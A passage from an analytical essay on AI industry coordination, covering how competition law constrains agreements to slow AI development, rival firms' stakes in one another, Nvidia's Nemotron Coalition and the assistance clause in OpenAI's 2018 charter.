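The companies may also have had political reasons to sign. Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that the industry's leaders were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. At least one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA. Signing a mild accord with a president who opposes regulation could help companies argue that stricter laws are unnecessary. They would have this reason to sign even if none of them feared a race.

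### What competition law allows

An agreement between AI firms on the pace of development could be illegal even if every firm wanted it for safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts usually don't weigh the benefits of an agreement to limit output before condemning it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay new models by six months, a court might see the delay as a limit on output that kept prices high. European law has a similar prohibition, with an exemption for agreements whose benefits reach consumers.

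Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of pacing who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The fear that companies would use safety as a cover also has a precedent. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, accusing them of using an agreement to share pollution-control research to delay the equipment. They settled without admitting it. Pooling safety research could also slow the work even if no firm intends it. In a model by Kamien and colleagues, this happens when firms share results but set their own budgets.

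The law permits pooling more readily than restraint. Under the 1984 law on joint research, courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition. A venture that notifies the government is also liable only for actual damages if it loses a case, rather than triple damages. Several smaller developers could probably train a model together under these rules, but a venture of all the leading developers would be much harder to defend.

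Competitors can usually tell each other about security flaws, but detailed reports on each other's unreleased models could help them coordinate prices and launch dates. An evaluator working inside a company could reduce this risk by telling rivals only whether the company had exceeded an agreed limit. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence.

Governments can remove most of the legal risk. Companies may jointly ask for a law, and once a law sets the pace, they can follow it without agreeing among themselves. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, and it gives companies that comply with the terms a defence against antitrust suits. The legal risk is therefore greatest for firms that want to slow down without government help, the case that Fudenberg and Koh study. In December 2024, the American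 authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which made it harder for firms to judge in advance what the law allowed.

### Chips, shares and a common model

Rivals have spent far more on each other's chips and shares than on any joint safety work. Anthropic buys computing capacity from Google and SpaceXAI, and Google held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the two companies revised their partnership in October 2025, and it kept the right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032.

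These costly commitments require the parties to pay for AI development, not to slow it or to build one system. Sellers of computing capacity earn money if their customers succeed, as do shareholders. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this lowers enmity because a rival's victory becomes less of a loss.

In the earlier example of open global investment, a near-equal rival would stop racing only if it owned more than 27% of the leader's project, while a weaker one needed only 2.4%. Google's smaller stake and continued development of Gemini fit the first figure. Microsoft is harder to explain, because it started well behind OpenAI and owned a large share, yet formed its own team to pursue superintelligence in November 2025. Its shares gave it money but not control, and a company that sells AI to millions of customers may not want to depend on one supplier. A financial stake in a rival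 therefore seems to reduce the motive to race less than these thresholds suggest.

Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, announced in March 2026, comes closer to building a model jointly. Nvidia and the French developer Mistral planned to train an open base model on Nvidia's computers, while other members, including Perplexity and Reflection, contributed data, tests and expertise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members.

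If the coalition publishes its model, free riding should keep the pool small unless one member values the result enough to pay for the others. Nvidia is such a member because it sells chips to almost everyone who runs an open model, and it can provide the computing power, the most expensive contribution. The other members gain a base model they could not easily afford alone. Because this pool combines laggards with a supplier, it could intensify the race by bringing the laggards closer to the leaders. The members also get publicity and a close relationship with the main seller of scarce chips, so some might have joined even if they expected little from the model.

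The most far-reaching promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and the charter sets no penalty for ignoring the clause. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google, but that doesn't prove a breach, because it may believe that neither meets the conditions or that it will build AGI first. The conditions are so broad that a breach would be hard to detect, so the clause gives rivals little assurance.

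Keeping the promise would also require OpenAI to give up more now than in 2018. In the earlier example of a leader and a laggard, before the laggard had spent any money, racing with a 30% chance of winning was worth 1 to it. Once both sides had paid for their projects, racing was worth 21. If OpenAI were that laggard, it would give up this value by assisting the leader for nothing. It would need about 23% of the joint project's prize to be no worse off, and the agreement would also have to satisfy its investors and the competition authorities.
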